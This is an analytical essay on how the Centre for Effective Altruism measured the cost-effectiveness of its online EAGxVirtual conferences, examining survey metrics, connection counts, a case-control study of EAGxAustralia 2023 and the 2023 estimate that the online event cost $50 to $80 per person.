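# EAGxVirtual's cost-effectiveness: what the Centre for Effective Altruism measured and what the figures show

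## The online conferences and how CEA measures its events

EAGxVirtual was an online conference for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, Ollie Base (2023) estimated that the conference cost about $50 to $80 per person and gave attendees roughly half the value they reported from in-person events. By these estimates, it was by far the most cost-effective event Base's programme ran in the second half of 2022.

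The programme belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the nonprofit that runs the movement's main conference series, EA Global. According to *10 years of EA Global*, CEA ran 24 of these conferences in their first decade, from 2015, for more than 18,000 attendees. CEA chooses the speakers and attendees, and mostly admits people who know the movement's ideas well and already act on them. EAGx conferences have local organisers, who choose the content and handle admissions with money and support from CEA. CEA explains in *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* that these conferences take a broader audience, usually from one country or region. EAGxVirtual was unusual among them because it wasn't tied to a region and accepted almost everyone who applied.

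### The online editions

CEA first moved a conference online in March 2020, because the coronavirus pandemic had ended its plans for an event in San Francisco. It announced on its event page, *EA Global* (2020), that on 21 and 22 March it would instead stream four hours of video a day, host question-and-answer threads on the movement's discussion forum, and give registered attendees a virtual room for one-to-one calls.

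The first EAGxVirtual opened on 12 June 2020. Groups in Berlin, Leipzig and Hamburg organised it with CEA and a German donation platform, and they made one-to-one meetings the main focus. *Applications are open for EAGxVirtual 2020* (2020) let people pay what they wanted above a $5 minimum and suggested $40. The organisers expected to break even if every registrant paid $40, so they were estimating a cost of about $40 per registrant, not far below the bottom of the range that Base later gave for the 2022 edition.

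In October 2021 CEA ran EA Global in London as a hybrid event. Staff said that in-person speakers and attendees were too busy for the online attendees, and that the organisers largely focused on the in-person side. Staff preferred to run separate online events.

EAGxVirtual returned on 21–23 October 2022, hosted by EA Anywhere, an effective altruism group that meets online, with support from CEA's events team. According to the announcement, *Save the date* (2022), the event's main goal was to help attendees find next steps they could take from wherever they lived. Almost 900 people joined, many of them at their first effective altruism conference, according to *Progress Open Thread* (2022). The 2023 claim is based on this edition. Two more followed, on 17–19 November 2023 and 15–17 November 2024, both free.

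The organisers Sasha, Dion and Ollie (2023) warned in *Curious about EAGxVirtual?* that what people do during the three-day online conference varies a lot. Attendees used Swapcard, the event app, to watch talks, join workshops and book one-to-one video meetings with people who could give advice or wanted some. They also went to scheduled meet-ups and explored Gathertown, a virtual venue where anyone can walk up to a group and start talking. According to CEA's *EAGxVirtual 2023* (2023), that year's programme opened on the Friday with introductory sessions and a careers fair, followed by more than 30 hours of streamed content over the weekend. Attendees could drop in when it suited them and watch recordings later, which makes them hard to count.

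In December 2025 CEA replaced EAGxVirtual with EA Connect. The format stayed very similar, but CEA's own team now ran the event, as a separate series outside the EAGx label. Under a new rule, people whom EA Global or an EAGx had recently accepted could book meetings with one another, while everyone else could book only with volunteer mentors. CEA reasoned that newcomers at past conferences had got more from structured mentoring than from unguided networking. That may well be right, but the rule also limits how many people a newcomer can meet one to one, so connection counts from EA Connect would not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

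EA Connect appears to have no 2026 edition. In autumn 2025 the series had its own heading in the calendar on EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* page. The calendar that the Centre for Effective Altruism published in November 2026 extended to October 2027 but did not list EA Connect. One-day in-person "EA Summits" in Paris and Seattle were scheduled for the first weekend of December, which had been EA Connect's weekend the year before. CEA might have skipped a year or dropped the series; it has not announced either.

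### What the surveys ask

CEA's most general measure is likelihood to recommend (LTR), the plain average of answers to a single question on a scale from 0 to 10. *Wrap Report*, a set of slides on the 2020 event, gives the question as "How likely is it that you would recommend EAGxVirtual to a friend or colleague?"

It used to turn the same answers into a net promoter score, a popular measure of customer loyalty. *Effective Altruists really love EA*, a write-up of an EA Global registration survey, has the formula:

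net promoter score = % answering 9 or 10 − % answering 0 to 6

People who answer 7 or 8 count towards the total but are neither added to nor subtracted from the score. Events with the same average answer can therefore get different scores. With an average of 8, the score is 0 if everyone answers 8, +50 if half answer 9 and half answer 7, and 0 if half answer 10 and half answer 6. In *Why CEA has stopped using Net Promoter Score*, CEA explained that it dropped the formula because attempts to replicate the original research had failed, the score did a poor job of predicting whether people actually recommend a product, and it needs larger samples than an average does.

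The average has its own weaknesses. SEADS, a group of volunteer data analysts in Switzerland, analysed CEA's event surveys from 2018 to 2020 to find which other answers were associated with a high LTR. Answers about people, such as feeling welcome or making new contacts, usually predicted it better than answers about talks or food. But the models explained only 13 to 21% of the variation, and LTR was not closely correlated with overall satisfaction, which a separate question measured, although CEA had expected it to be. A high LTR is therefore a positive but vague sign.

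To measure cost-effectiveness, CEA relies on connections instead. Base describes an attendee's new connection as someone from the event "who they now feel comfortable asking for a favour". An old acquaintance counts if the attendee would not have felt able to ask before the event. CEA considers this a fairly high bar, and it is certainly higher than swapping contact details. But one commenter on the 2023 analysis pointed out that "favour" could mean anything from a quick introduction by text message to something out of *The Godfather*, and said that, six months after a conference, the number of new people they would really ask had dropped to about zero. The commenter proposed measuring how large a favour people would ask for, and for how long they would still ask it. That would be a better measure, though the survey would be unpleasant to fill in.

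Base introduced the "impactful connection" to measure the quality of connections. The follow-up survey asked attendees how many of their connections "might accelerate (or have accelerated) you on your path to impact", and gave as examples someone who might lead them to a job or become a collaborator. Because the question includes the word "might", the answers depend a lot on how optimistic respondents are, and Base expected people to apply different standards.

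Plan changes are closer to what CEA says it wants. The 2020 survey included "A minor plan change" and "A major plan change" in a list of valuable experiences, along with others such as making an important connection or changing one's mind about a key idea. In its reply to *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024), an outside evaluation, CEA said that it typically aims for concrete changes, such as new roles, opportunities and collaborators, and that much of an event's value often comes from just a few cases.

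If CEA is right about that, surveys are a poor way to find the value. For example, if one attendee in a hundred at a large event changes career because of it, a random sample of 60 answers will miss all of those people more than half the time. Base tried to capture such cases with another measure, the impact point. He read attendees' written accounts and scored them from 1 (meeting someone who inspires you to take a cause or an opportunity more seriously) to 50 (starting a project). The scores are one person's judgements, and Base said a second round of scoring might give different results.

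### From answers to a cost per connection

The arithmetic is short:

connections = attendees × average number reported per respondent

cost per connection = total cost ÷ connections

Substituting the first line into the second shows that cost per connection equals cost per attendee divided by the average number of connections per attendee. An event can therefore do well on this measure by costing less per attendee or by producing more connections per attendee.

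EAGxCDMX 2025, a conference held in Mexico City in March, is a good worked example because its organisers published a full budget. They spent $120,849 on 182 attendees, or $664 each. Survey respondents reported about 9.4 new connections on average, which gives roughly 1,714 connections across all attendees, at a cost of about $70 each.

However, only 60 of the 182 people filled in the survey. They account for about 565 of the connections. The other two thirds of the total is an estimate, which assumes that the people who didn't respond made as many connections on average as those who did. The table recalculates the figure under other assumptions.

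| Assumption | Connections | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers' method | 1,714 | $71 |
| Non-respondents made half as many connections | 1,140 | $106 |
| Non-respondents made none | 565 | $214 |
| Every connection is mutual and counts once | 857 | $141 |
| Organisers' pay left out of the cost | 1,714 | $49 |
| Mutual connections count once, and pay left out | 857 | $99 |

Non-response is the most worrying of these problems for online events. More engaged attendees are probably more likely both to answer the survey and to make connections, and CEA expects this bias to be worse online, where some attendees spend the whole weekend in meetings and others watch one talk. Online attendees also answer less often. At the hybrid London conference in 2021, 74% of in-person attendees completed the survey, compared with 39% of online attendees. CEA tested for the bias there by comparing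 in-person attendees who answered early and unprompted with those who answered only after it offered free books. If keen attendees were inflating the average, the early group should have reported more connections, and broadly they did not. This is reassuring about the in-person results, but the check didn't cover online attendees, among whom CEA expects more bias.

The totals can also count the same connection twice. If Ana and Ben meet and each would now ask the other a favour, both report a connection and the total rises by two. The Mexico City organisers halved their totals in 2023 and 2024 to allow for this, then stopped in 2025 to match other CEA-supported events. Halving probably overcorrects, because some connections are one-way. For example, a student may feel able to ask a researcher for help when the researcher wouldn't think of asking the student. Whether totals are halved makes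 little difference when comparing two events that use the same method and have a similar share of mutual connections, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a connection is worth $70.

Comparisons over time can easily go wrong when the method changes, as the last row of the table shows. When the same organisers calculated cost per connection in 2024, they halved the number of connections and left their own pay out of the cost. Calculated that way, the 2025 event cost $99 per connection instead of $71.

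Attendance is also harder to define online than at a physical venue, where an attendee is someone who turned up. For the 2023 edition, Berezhnoi (2023), in *Progress Open Thread*, wrote that more than 1,300 people had "joined", while the following year's announcement, *Apply now to EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024), gave a figure of 1,400 people registering. In 2024 the organisers streamed the talks to everyone, registered or not (*EAGxVirtual 2024*, 2024), so a viewer could see most of the speakers without being counted in any attendance figure.

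The $50 and $80 in the 2023 claim come from this same ambiguity. Base got the lower figure by counting everyone who registered, and the higher one by counting only people who were online at the event for at least a few hours. If both figures use the same total cost, there were about 1.6 registrants for every person who took part. The choice also affects the cost per connection, because multiplying the survey average by all registrants assigns new connections to people who never logged in. Survey respondents are mostly people who showed up, so $80 is the better figure to compare with what they report.

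## What attendees reported, at the event and months later

Most of the evidence about CEA's online conferences comes from surveys that attendees fill in as the event ends, before they've had time to do anything differently. In 2020 and 2021, attendees liked the better online events about as much as in-person ones, but made roughly half as many new connections.

### At the end of the event

EA Global: Virtual, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) moved online in March 2020 at less than a month's notice, met about half its goals. CEA's *Mid-year update (2020)* reports that 456 people used the networking app, at most 325 watched the stream at any one time, and the average likelihood to recommend (LTR) was 7.82. CEA found the three case studies of strong impact it wanted, and 89% of respondents felt welcome, against a target of 80%. But LTR fell short of EA Global: London 2019, and respondents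 reported an average of 4.4 new people they'd feel comfortable contacting, below the target of five and the 9.6 reported in London. Only 37% made at least five such connections, compared with 80% in London.

London was a harder comparison than San Francisco, whose conference the online event replaced. In its review of 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism reported an average of 7.2 connections per person at the previous San Francisco conference. The online event produced 61% as many connections per person as that conference and 46% as many as London.

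EAGxVirtual went much better three months later. It drew 1,424 people against a target of 1,000, and its net promoter score was 43 against a target of 30. CEA described the event's LTR of 8.44 as in line with in-person events, which is fair because EA Global conferences normally scored between 8.2 and 8.5. The three in-person EAGx conferences of 2019 are arguably a closer match. All three scored slightly higher, from 8.53 to 8.63, but differences that small could easily be noise.

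| Event | Format | LTR | New connections per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global: San Francisco 2019 | In person | 8.21 | 7.2 |
| EA Global: London 2019 | In person | 8.51 | 9.6 |
| EA Global: Virtual, March 2020 | Online | 7.82 | 4.4 |
| EAGxVirtual, June 2020 | Online | 8.44 | 4.9 |
| EA Student Summit 2020 | Online | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| EA Global: London 2021, in-person attendees | Hybrid | 9.1 | 10.24 |
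| EA Global: London 2021, online attendees | Hybrid | 8.1 | 2.41 |

CEA staff said EAGxVirtual was much more successful at changing attendees' minds, especially first-timers'. About a third of respondents had changed their mind about something, and half reported a minor change of plan. But first-timers made fewer connections than people who had been to a conference before, and fewer people made an important connection than in London in 2019. Staff took the shortfall in connections seriously because attendees consistently named one-to-one meetings and new connections as their most valuable experiences.

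Data from the networking app provide a rough check on the survey. The app recorded 2,495 meetings among 1,389 active users. If each meeting had two people, the average user had about 3.6 meetings, but survey respondents reported an average of 4.9 new people they could ask for a favour. Respondents may have met some of these people in group sessions or on Slack, where more than 1,000 people joined the discussion. The gap could also arise if keen attendees were more likely to answer the survey. At least 350 people filled it in, equivalent to about a quarter of the app's active users.

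The EA Student Summit, another online event that year, separated major plan changes from minor ones. Of 192 respondents, 12 reported a major change, 78 reported a minor one, and 102 reported making an important connection, such as a possible job or collaborator. One student had found six others from the University of Edinburgh and was setting up a society with them. CEA hopes for this kind of result, but the society was still only an intention at the end of the conference.

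CEA counted 4,252 attendees across its six online events in 2020, up from about 1,555 at the previous year's in-person events. The average likelihood to recommend (LTR) score was 8.2, down from 8.5 in 2019, and new connections per person fell from 8.4 to 4.6.

At the hybrid EA Global: London in October 2021, about 900 people came in person and 630 joined online. In-person attendees gave it a net promoter score of 73 and online attendees gave it 29. CEA's estimate of the total number of connections is easy to reproduce:

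in person: 900 × 10.24 ≈ 9,200

online: 630 × 2.41 ≈ 1,500

total ≈ 10,700

Online attendees made up 41% of attendance and produced 14% of the connections. CEA said the online side of the event had underperformed. When someone who had missed the Bay Area conference asked in 2025 for online access to EA Global, staff cited the London figures as a reason not to offer it.

The London figures are a good argument against hybrid conferences but a poor guide to EAGxVirtual, where everyone was online and no one had the option of talking in person instead. Attendees of the fully online events in 2020 made almost twice as many connections as London's online guests. Using the London ratio of about four to one would therefore understate how many connections a fully online event can produce. The 2020 averages suggest a ratio closer to two to one.

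None of these counts measures quality. In an update written shortly before the London conference, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it focused on connections because past surveys, including one by the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested they were the main source of its events' impact. Even if that is true of connections in general, it may not be true of the extra ones that come from a bigger guest list. One commenter on the London results argued that doubling the number of junior attendees mostly adds connections between junior people, while senior people have to go through more meetings to find a good match. CEA's events team largely agreed and said it was working on a way to count the connections that produce results. The objection seems stronger for EAGxVirtual, which accepted almost everyone who applied.

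### What goes with a high recommendation score

EAGxVirtual nearly matched the LTR of in-person events with about half the connections, so the two measures don't always rise and fall together. SEADS's analysis of nine events gives some idea of what is associated with a high LTR. CEA had also supplied surveys from 2016 and 2017, but the analysts dropped them because the questions were too different.

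They picked one survey answer, such as LTR, and tested how well a statistical model could predict it from all the others. They sorted the other questions into three groups: community (feeling welcome, meeting new people), content (the quality of talks) and logistics (such as the food). They then ranked the questions by how much each one improved the model's predictions.

Community questions mattered more than content questions for the London conferences of 2018 and 2019, the three EAGx conferences of 2019, and EAGxVirtual. Content mattered more for the March 2020 online event. SEADS suggested that the talks there might have been unusually good, or the socialising unusually bad because Slack and similar tools had replaced meeting face to face. By June the organisers had added an icebreaker session and more Slack moderators. The lesson for anyone planning an online conference would be to work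 on getting people to meet, and I see little in the later editions' programmes that contradicts it.

That lesson depends on LTR being worth raising, which the analysis can't establish. Even the community answers predicted LTR only weakly, and the direction of cause is unclear. Someone who is enjoying the weekend may talk to more people, feel more welcome and recommend the event, without any of these causing the others. At San Francisco in 2019, the one event where CEA also asked how strongly people would recommend effective altruism in general, the answers correlated well with LTR. LTR may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm that attendees brought with them.

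Even a proven causal link from connections to LTR would leave open the most important question, which is whether people who gave a conference 10 went on to do more than people who gave it 7. SEADS could not test this because it had no data on what attendees did afterwards. In *A reflection on EA Global London*, which covers the 2025 conference, CEA said that it wants to understand the event's impact beyond LTR.

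### Months later

One attendee said that at each EA Global they got excited about possible projects and wrote in the end-of-event survey that the conference had been extremely useful, but the projects never happened. CEA staff agreed that this occurs. When they survey attendees again, usually about three months after an event, they find that some plans have faded while many others have gone ahead. They can use those answers to discount what people claimed at the time.

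Far fewer people reply months later. If 5 to 10% of attendees replied, a conference of 900 would yield 45 to 90 answers, probably weighted towards people with something to report. Base, who posts on the movement's forum as OllieBase, said that people answering after three to six months often don't really remember their conversations. He thought this might mean that nothing very valuable had happened, but that frequent conference-goers could also struggle to recall an event that had mattered. CEA also looks at surveys that ask people, often years later, how they found their work. These avoid the enthusiasm people feel just after an event, but they mostly reach people who stayed involved.

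All of these surveys ask people to judge what a conference did for them. For an evaluation published in 2024, James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, who were on the organising committee of EAGxAustralia 2023, instead asked attendees about their current views and recent behaviour before the conference and again six months later. They then compared the changes with those among people who hadn't gone.

The conference took place in Melbourne in September 2023. Fodor and Tidmarsh invited all roughly 300 accepted applicants to complete the first survey, and closed it the night before the conference opened. They recruited the comparison group in October and November from the EAGx mailing list, Facebook groups, personal invitations and people who had been accepted but did not attend. The first survey drew 65 attendees and 69 non-attendees. The second, completed between March and May 2024, drew 38 attendees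 and 40 non-attendees after reminders, personal messages, a sticker and a donation of A$50 to a charity each respondent chose.

The survey had 21 questions. Respondents reported how many effective altruism events they had attended in the past six months, how many people in the community they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated, and how important the movement's principles were to their lives. They rated eight causes from 0 to 4, and said how recently they had done each of eight things, such as reading the movement's forum or applying for a job at one of its organisations. They also described their plans for improving the world.

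For each numerical question, the estimated effect was a difference in differences:

effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (non-attendees after − non-attendees before)

Of the 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant effect. Attendees' average donations rose by A$43 and non-attendees' fell by A$1,263, giving an apparent effect of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't think the effect was real, because many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June, which fell within the six months covered by the first survey but not the second. Without the respondents who seemed to have done this, the difference shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant. The two groups barely changed on the other measures, and Fodor and Tidmarsh said they could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures.

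The question about favours is the most relevant here because it uses nearly the same test as CEA's count of new connections. Before the conference, attendees knew an average of 12.9 people they could ask for a favour. CEA's in-person events in 2019 had produced 8.4 new connections per person. If the Melbourne attendees had made that many, kept them all and lost no older ones, their average should have risen to about 21, but it did not rise significantly. Reported connections may be worth less than they sound, perhaps because people overcount them while the event is fresh or because each year's connections replace the previous year's.

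### How much the null result shows

The most straightforward objection is that the sample was small. Willem Sleegers built a calculator to estimate the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. With groups of this size, the power to detect a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales was about 23%. Reaching the conventional 80% would have taken around 200 people in each group. A difference of 0.2 points may not be trivial, since it could mean that one person in five moved up a level, for example from having last read the forum weeks ago to having read it this week. The calculation is approximate because it didn't use the study's own data.

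Fodor and Tidmarsh argued that their survey could detect effects because it had found clear differences between the groups at the start. A commenter pointed out that those differences were large, and that one conference would probably cause a much smaller change. Fodor and Tidmarsh accepted that they couldn't have detected effects below about 15 to 20% on most measures.

The differences between the groups at the start are a problem. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for non-attendees, and knew far more people in the community, but had donated about a third as much. The authors guessed that the comparison group contained more working professionals and fewer students, though they hadn't asked anyone's age. They replied to critics that the groups didn't need to start level, as long as they would have been heading in the same direction without the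 conference.

That assumption might well be wrong. People may be most likely to attend when their involvement is at a peak. If so, their involvement would normally fall afterwards, and a conference that kept it steady would appear to have no effect in this study. The authors called this the biggest issue with their analysis, but still thought a strong effect should have shown up in the six months after the conference. That seems right to me for large effects on the typical attendee, but much less so for modest ones.

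The study was also too small to provide much evidence about rare, large benefits, and most of its questions would not have detected a major career change anyway. One commenter was already donating half their income and helping to run a local group before switching to lead a biosecurity team. They thought their impact had risen a great deal, but someone already that committed could not have scored much higher on events attended or articles read. The question about plans was the most likely to detect such a switch, but Fodor and Tidmarsh found no consistent pattern in the answers and left them out of the analysis.

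OllieBase, replying for CEA, which looks mainly for plan changes, said he did not expect the study to alter CEA's account of how its events work. But he conceded that CEA often claims to change attitudes and behaviour, and that the result counted against this. He also found it interesting that the study showed no lasting effect on connections or donations, both of which CEA wants to increase.

Fodor and Tidmarsh had themselves raised the possibility that a few people get most of the benefit, but warned against letting it obscure the lack of evidence that most attendees had changed. A conference could do little for most people and still be worth its cost because of a few, but showing this would require finding those few and checking what they would have done otherwise. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested taking about sixty applicants on the borderline of acceptance at a larger conference, admitting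 half at random, and surveying everyone six months later. Random admission would address the problem of mismatched groups, though sixty people would be too few to detect small or rare effects, and borderline applicants may not benefit in the same way as others.

Fodor and Tidmarsh studied an in-person event, so their result is not evidence that EAGxVirtual fails to change people, or that it does better or worse than an in-person conference. They also didn't analyse first-time attendees separately. EAGxVirtual had many of these, and several commenters say they have the most to gain. An online version of the study could have a better comparison group. Fodor and Tidmarsh wanted to compare attendees with people who were accepted but didn't come, but there were too few of them in Melbourne. EAGxVirtual has plenty, because so many people register and never really take part. They are probably less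 keen than those who do take part, but they were at least interested in going.

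## The 2023 estimate that EAGxVirtual was the most cost-effective event

The estimate for EAGxVirtual first appeared in an appendix to *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, a July 2023 post by Ollie Base, who now posts as Ollie Rodriguez. He ran the programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that supported EAGx conferences and made grants for smaller events, mostly retreats, and he spent about 50 hours working out which of the two produced more value per dollar. He found that the conferences did. An anonymous commenter thought the appendix might be the most important finding in the post and wished it had been at the top. Rodriguez replied that an earlier draft had put it there, and that moving it was perhaps a mistake.

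### How Rodriguez compared the events

In February and March 2023, Rodriguez surveyed people who had attended an EAGx conference or a CEA-funded retreat in the second half of 2022. About 500 replied, three to eight months after their event, and about 90% of them had been to an EAGx. He asked how many new connections they had made, how many of those were impactful, how they had been valuable, and what else attendees had got from the event. He averaged the answers about new connections with those attendees gave as the event ended.

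He multiplied each event's average by its attendance, then subtracted the share of the value that would have existed without CEA's support. He estimated this share at 16% for EAGx conferences and 35% for retreats, after asking organisers what they would have done otherwise. He expected both figures to be too low, because some organisers said they had no other possible funders when they probably did.

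Rodriguez awarded impact points on the scale below, and gave fewer if the attendee thought the outcome might have happened anyway.

| Points | What the attendee reported |
|---|---|
| 50 | Starting a project in one of the movement's cause areas |
| 20 | Getting a job, internship or full-time grant at an effective altruist organisation |
| 10 | Shifting their focus to one of those cause areas |
| 5 | Meeting someone they intend to work with later on a project |
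| 1 | Meeting someone who inspires them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously |

The scale is steep because Rodriguez expected a few outcomes to account for much of an event's value. The top three stories made up 20 to 55% of each event's reported impact, though he acknowledged that this is partly a result of the steep scale. Many positive answers scored nothing, including one from someone who had received "very interesting recommendations" about their career plans. In the *Progress Open Thread* for the 2022 online conference, one attendee described finding a potential collaborator on a farmed animal welfare project, which would probably earn 5 points if the two planned to work together. The same person had known one or two people in the movement before, and now had 10 to 15 they could ask for a favour.

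On his main question, Rodriguez found that attendees got about as much from a conference as from a retreat, but a conference cost about $880 per person and a retreat $1,573. His best guess was that conferences were 1.8 times as cost-effective, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 3. The difference in cost per person explains almost all of that advantage, and EAGxVirtual also stands out for its low cost per person.

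### Online against in person

The first four rows of this table are Rodriguez's figures. The $880 is his average for EAGx conferences as a group. Dividing cost per person by each outcome gives the last three rows.

| | EAGxVirtual | In-person EAGx |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $50–80 | $880 |
| New connections per person | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Impactful connections per person | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Impact points per person | 0.4 | 1.1 |
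| Cost per new connection | $14–22 | $113 |
| Cost per impactful connection | $33–53 | $267 |
| Cost per impact point | $125–200 | $800 |

EAGxVirtual therefore produced between four and eight times as much per dollar, depending on the measure and on which online cost you use. Rodriguez wrote that it cost about a tenth as much per person and gave attendees about half the value. The commenter who wanted the finding at the top called this a "10x(!) difference in cost-effectiveness", but the tenfold difference is in cost alone. Because attendees got about half the value, the difference in cost-effectiveness is about fivefold.

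The lower end of the range is more believable because the outcome averages come from people who took part, so they should be used with the $80 figure. At $80, the advantage is about fivefold for both kinds of connection and fourfold for impact points.

The impact-point comparison is also by far the least reliable, because it depends on rare events in a small sample. Rodriguez didn't publish the number of replies for each conference. If EAGx attendees sent about 450 replies, spread evenly over six conferences, about 75 came from EAGxVirtual. One more person getting a job because of the event would have raised its average from 0.4 to 0.67. If the 0.4 already includes one such job, removing it would lower the average to 0.13, and EAGxVirtual would be only 1.3 times as cost-effective as the in-person conferences.

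Rodriguez didn't break down the online event's cost either. For the EAGx conferences as a group, he added staff and organiser time to about $2.6 million of other spending, for a total of $3.14 million. He didn't say whether he did the same for EAGxVirtual. Leaving out that time wouldn't change the result, since the online event would have had to cost at least $320 per person for the in-person conferences to match it on any of the three measures.

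### Which conferences the $880 covers

A more interesting problem is that the $880 may itself include EAGxVirtual. Rodriguez's footnote names five conferences, in Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley, and the overview of his series, *CEA Community Events Retrospective*, lists the same five. But the averages he gives for EAGx conferences in his main comparison, 7.1 new connections and 3.0 impactful ones, are lower than the 7.8 and 3.3 he gives for in-person conferences in the appendix. Adding EAGxVirtual as a sixth event reproduces both:

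new connections: (5 × 7.8 + 3.7) ÷ 6 = 7.1

impactful connections: (5 × 3.3 + 1.5) ÷ 6 = 3.0

Rodriguez's count of 3,568 attendees is also hard to explain without a sixth event. The event page for *EAGxRotterdam 2022* mentions up to 500 people, and the one for *EAGxSingapore 2022* lists an expected attendance of over 200. Berkeley drew about 550 and Australia 284, while Berlin's organisers planned for 500 to 1,000. Even with 1,000 in Berlin, the five events total only about 2,500, unless Singapore drew far more than 200. *Save the date EAGxVirtual 2023* (2023) put the online conference's attendance at 900, which would fill most of the gap.

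If those 900 people are in the total, they pull down the average cost. Removing them, along with $72,000 for their share of the spending at $80 each, gives a purely in-person figure:

($3,140,000 − $72,000) ÷ (3,568 − 900) ≈ $1,150 per person

At $1,150, EAGxVirtual's advantage would be five- to sevenfold instead of four- to fivefold. This is an inference from rounded numbers, but if it is right, Rodriguez's analysis understated the advantage.

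His sample probably also made in-person events look more expensive than they need to be. In a December 2025 comment on the post *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)*, Rodriguez said he thought high spending on community building in 2022 had inflated his costs. But with the same outcomes as in 2022, in-person conferences would need to cost only about $170 per person to match EAGxVirtual on new connections, or $220 to match it on impact points.

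Some retreats may already be that cheap. A commenter on the 2025 post calculated that retreats funded through CEA's group support had a median grant of $137 per attendee for university groups and $214 for city and national groups. If attendees made 6.8 new connections each, as they did at the retreats Rodriguez studied, a connection would cost $20 to $31, close to the online conference's $22. Shorter, cheaper retreats may well produce fewer connections. EA Netherlands, a national group, reported an average of 4.6 across four of its own retreats, which would put the cost at $30 to $47. The grants also understate the cost of some retreats, where participants paid part of the bill. Rodriguez's claim covers only the events his programme ran in half a year of unusually high spending, so it doesn't show that online events are more cost-effective than every kind of in-person event.

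### One person's scoring

The anonymous commenter worried that such a steep scale could hide real differences between events, and asked what would happen with a flatter one. Rodriguez tried capping the scores at 5. This affected 18 responses, all from EAGx attendees, and raised the cost per impact point at EAGx conferences from $1,219 to $1,639. (These figures are higher than the $800 in the table partly because they exclude the 16% of value that Rodriguez thought would have existed without CEA.) The retreats' cost per point stayed at about $1,700, so the conferences' lead nearly disappeared. Rodriguez accepted that his results were sensitive to the scoring, but still thought it reasonable to give high scores a lot of weight, because CEA wants its events to lead to people finding jobs and forming teams.

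He didn't say how many of the 18 had attended online. The cap removed about a quarter of all EAGx points. If it removed them only from in-person conferences, EAGxVirtual's advantage on this measure would grow from fourfold to more than fivefold. If it instead halved the online average and cut the in-person average by a quarter, the advantage would shrink to less than threefold. EAGxVirtual stays ahead in both cases, but the size of its lead depends heavily on a few people.

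Another commenter thought 50 people taking a cause more seriously was better than one person starting a project, and feared that organisers would design events to score well on the scale. Rodriguez said that by "project" he meant something like several months of full-time work for at least two people, and that he had rarely awarded the 50 points. He was tentatively happy for organisers to encourage newcomers to try things.

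Any scale is also limited by the self-reports it scores. A commenter called Isaac pointed out that someone whose priorities shifted at a conference, which can be very valuable, might write only that they had a good time and felt more excited. People may also credit an event with a job or grant they would have got anyway. Rodriguez agreed, and said he often wished people had written more about something that seemed small to them. He followed up with several people whose stories looked important. Under-reporting is probably a bigger problem for EAGxVirtual, because so many of its attendees were new to the movement and had the most room to change their minds.

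Rodriguez (2023), in *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, sorted the same written answers by type of benefit and found that learning came up more often than connections, even though the survey had asked directly about connections. David Moss replied with data from the EA Survey, a separate survey of the movement, in which people credited EA Global and EAGx with connections more often than with learning. Despite finding more mentions of learning, Rodriguez leaned towards connections as the thing organisers should focus on, because people can also learn about careers and causes from websites, podcasts and newsletters. The argument applies even more strongly online, where people could watch free recordings instead of a streamed talk. The gain from meeting people is therefore probably a better guide to what EAGxVirtual adds.

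### Small benefits at a tiny cost

Jack, who ran an effective altruist organisation, objected that even a very small benefit will look cost-effective if costs are low enough. One for the World, a charity that encourages people to pledge donations, had hosted an online conference for 75 people for $200, and he didn't know anyone who thought the format was any good. At $2.67 per person, that event would have beaten the in-person conferences' $113 per connection if just one attendee in 42 had made a single connection.

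Jack is right that a ratio can't show whether an event was worth attending, but EAGxVirtual isn't an extreme case. At $80 per person, it needed 0.7 connections per attendee to match the in-person conferences on cost per connection, and respondents reported 3.7.

His point matters more when someone could attend either event. Sending that person to an in-person conference costs about $800 more and produces about 4.1 more connections:

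($880 − $80) ÷ (7.8 − 3.7) ≈ $195 per extra connection

By the same method, each extra impact point costs about $1,140. A funder who thinks a connection is worth $300 should pay for the in-person place, even though the online one has a much better ratio. People who can't travel, or who have been turned down by an in-person conference, don't have that choice, and for them the online event looks like an obvious bargain. The anonymous commenter listed parents, people with several jobs and rejected applicants among those who would gain, and the 2022 conference drew people from 75 countries. Rodriguez didn't plan to switch entirely to online events, and these figures are a good reason to keep the in-person ones.

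### Whether the connections last

The commenter who found nobody left to ask for a favour six months after a conference also thought that counting connections favours events where people have many "amiable and forgettable conversations". They had been to about five EA Global or EAGx conferences and one retreat, and a decade later still considered almost everyone from the retreat a friend. But they liked EAGxVirtual, partly because it took less time and energy. They had set up its virtual venue, and thought its careers fair worked better than a physical one because people waiting at a stand could listen in, so one answer often helped three or more of them.

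Rodriguez trusted the count of new connections more than his other measures because people gave about the same number when he asked again months later. When CEA (2023) published data from its programmes in a mid-year update, a reader compared the survey to asking children at the end of summer camp how many friends they plan to stay in touch with, and expected the number of connections to fall within a month. A member of the events team replied that, surprisingly, it stays roughly the same after a few months, while likelihood to recommend dips slightly.

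This is decent evidence against the idea that people simply get carried away on the last day. It would be stronger if CEA had published answers from the same people at both times, because those who reply months later may be the ones who kept in touch. Fodor and Tidmarsh's Melbourne study, however, found no significant lasting increase in such connections. The reader had suggested waiting a year and asking people how many favours they had asked of those they met. That would test the connections more directly than asking about the same feeling twice.

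This changes the comparison between formats only if online connections fade at a different rate from in-person ones. They might well fade faster, since people have less to remember from a 30-minute video call than from a weekend spent together. If half of the online connections faded and none of the in-person ones did, EAGxVirtual's advantage on new connections would fall from about 5 times to 2.6 times.

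### What attendees' time is worth

The costs so far cover only the organisers and leave out attendees' time, which one commenter suspected was large enough to change the result. The commenter guessed that an online conference takes up about half as much of a weekend as an in-person one. With half the connections in half the time, the two formats would be about equally good per hour of attendees' time. Rodriguez agreed that EAGxVirtual looks less impressive per hour than per dollar.

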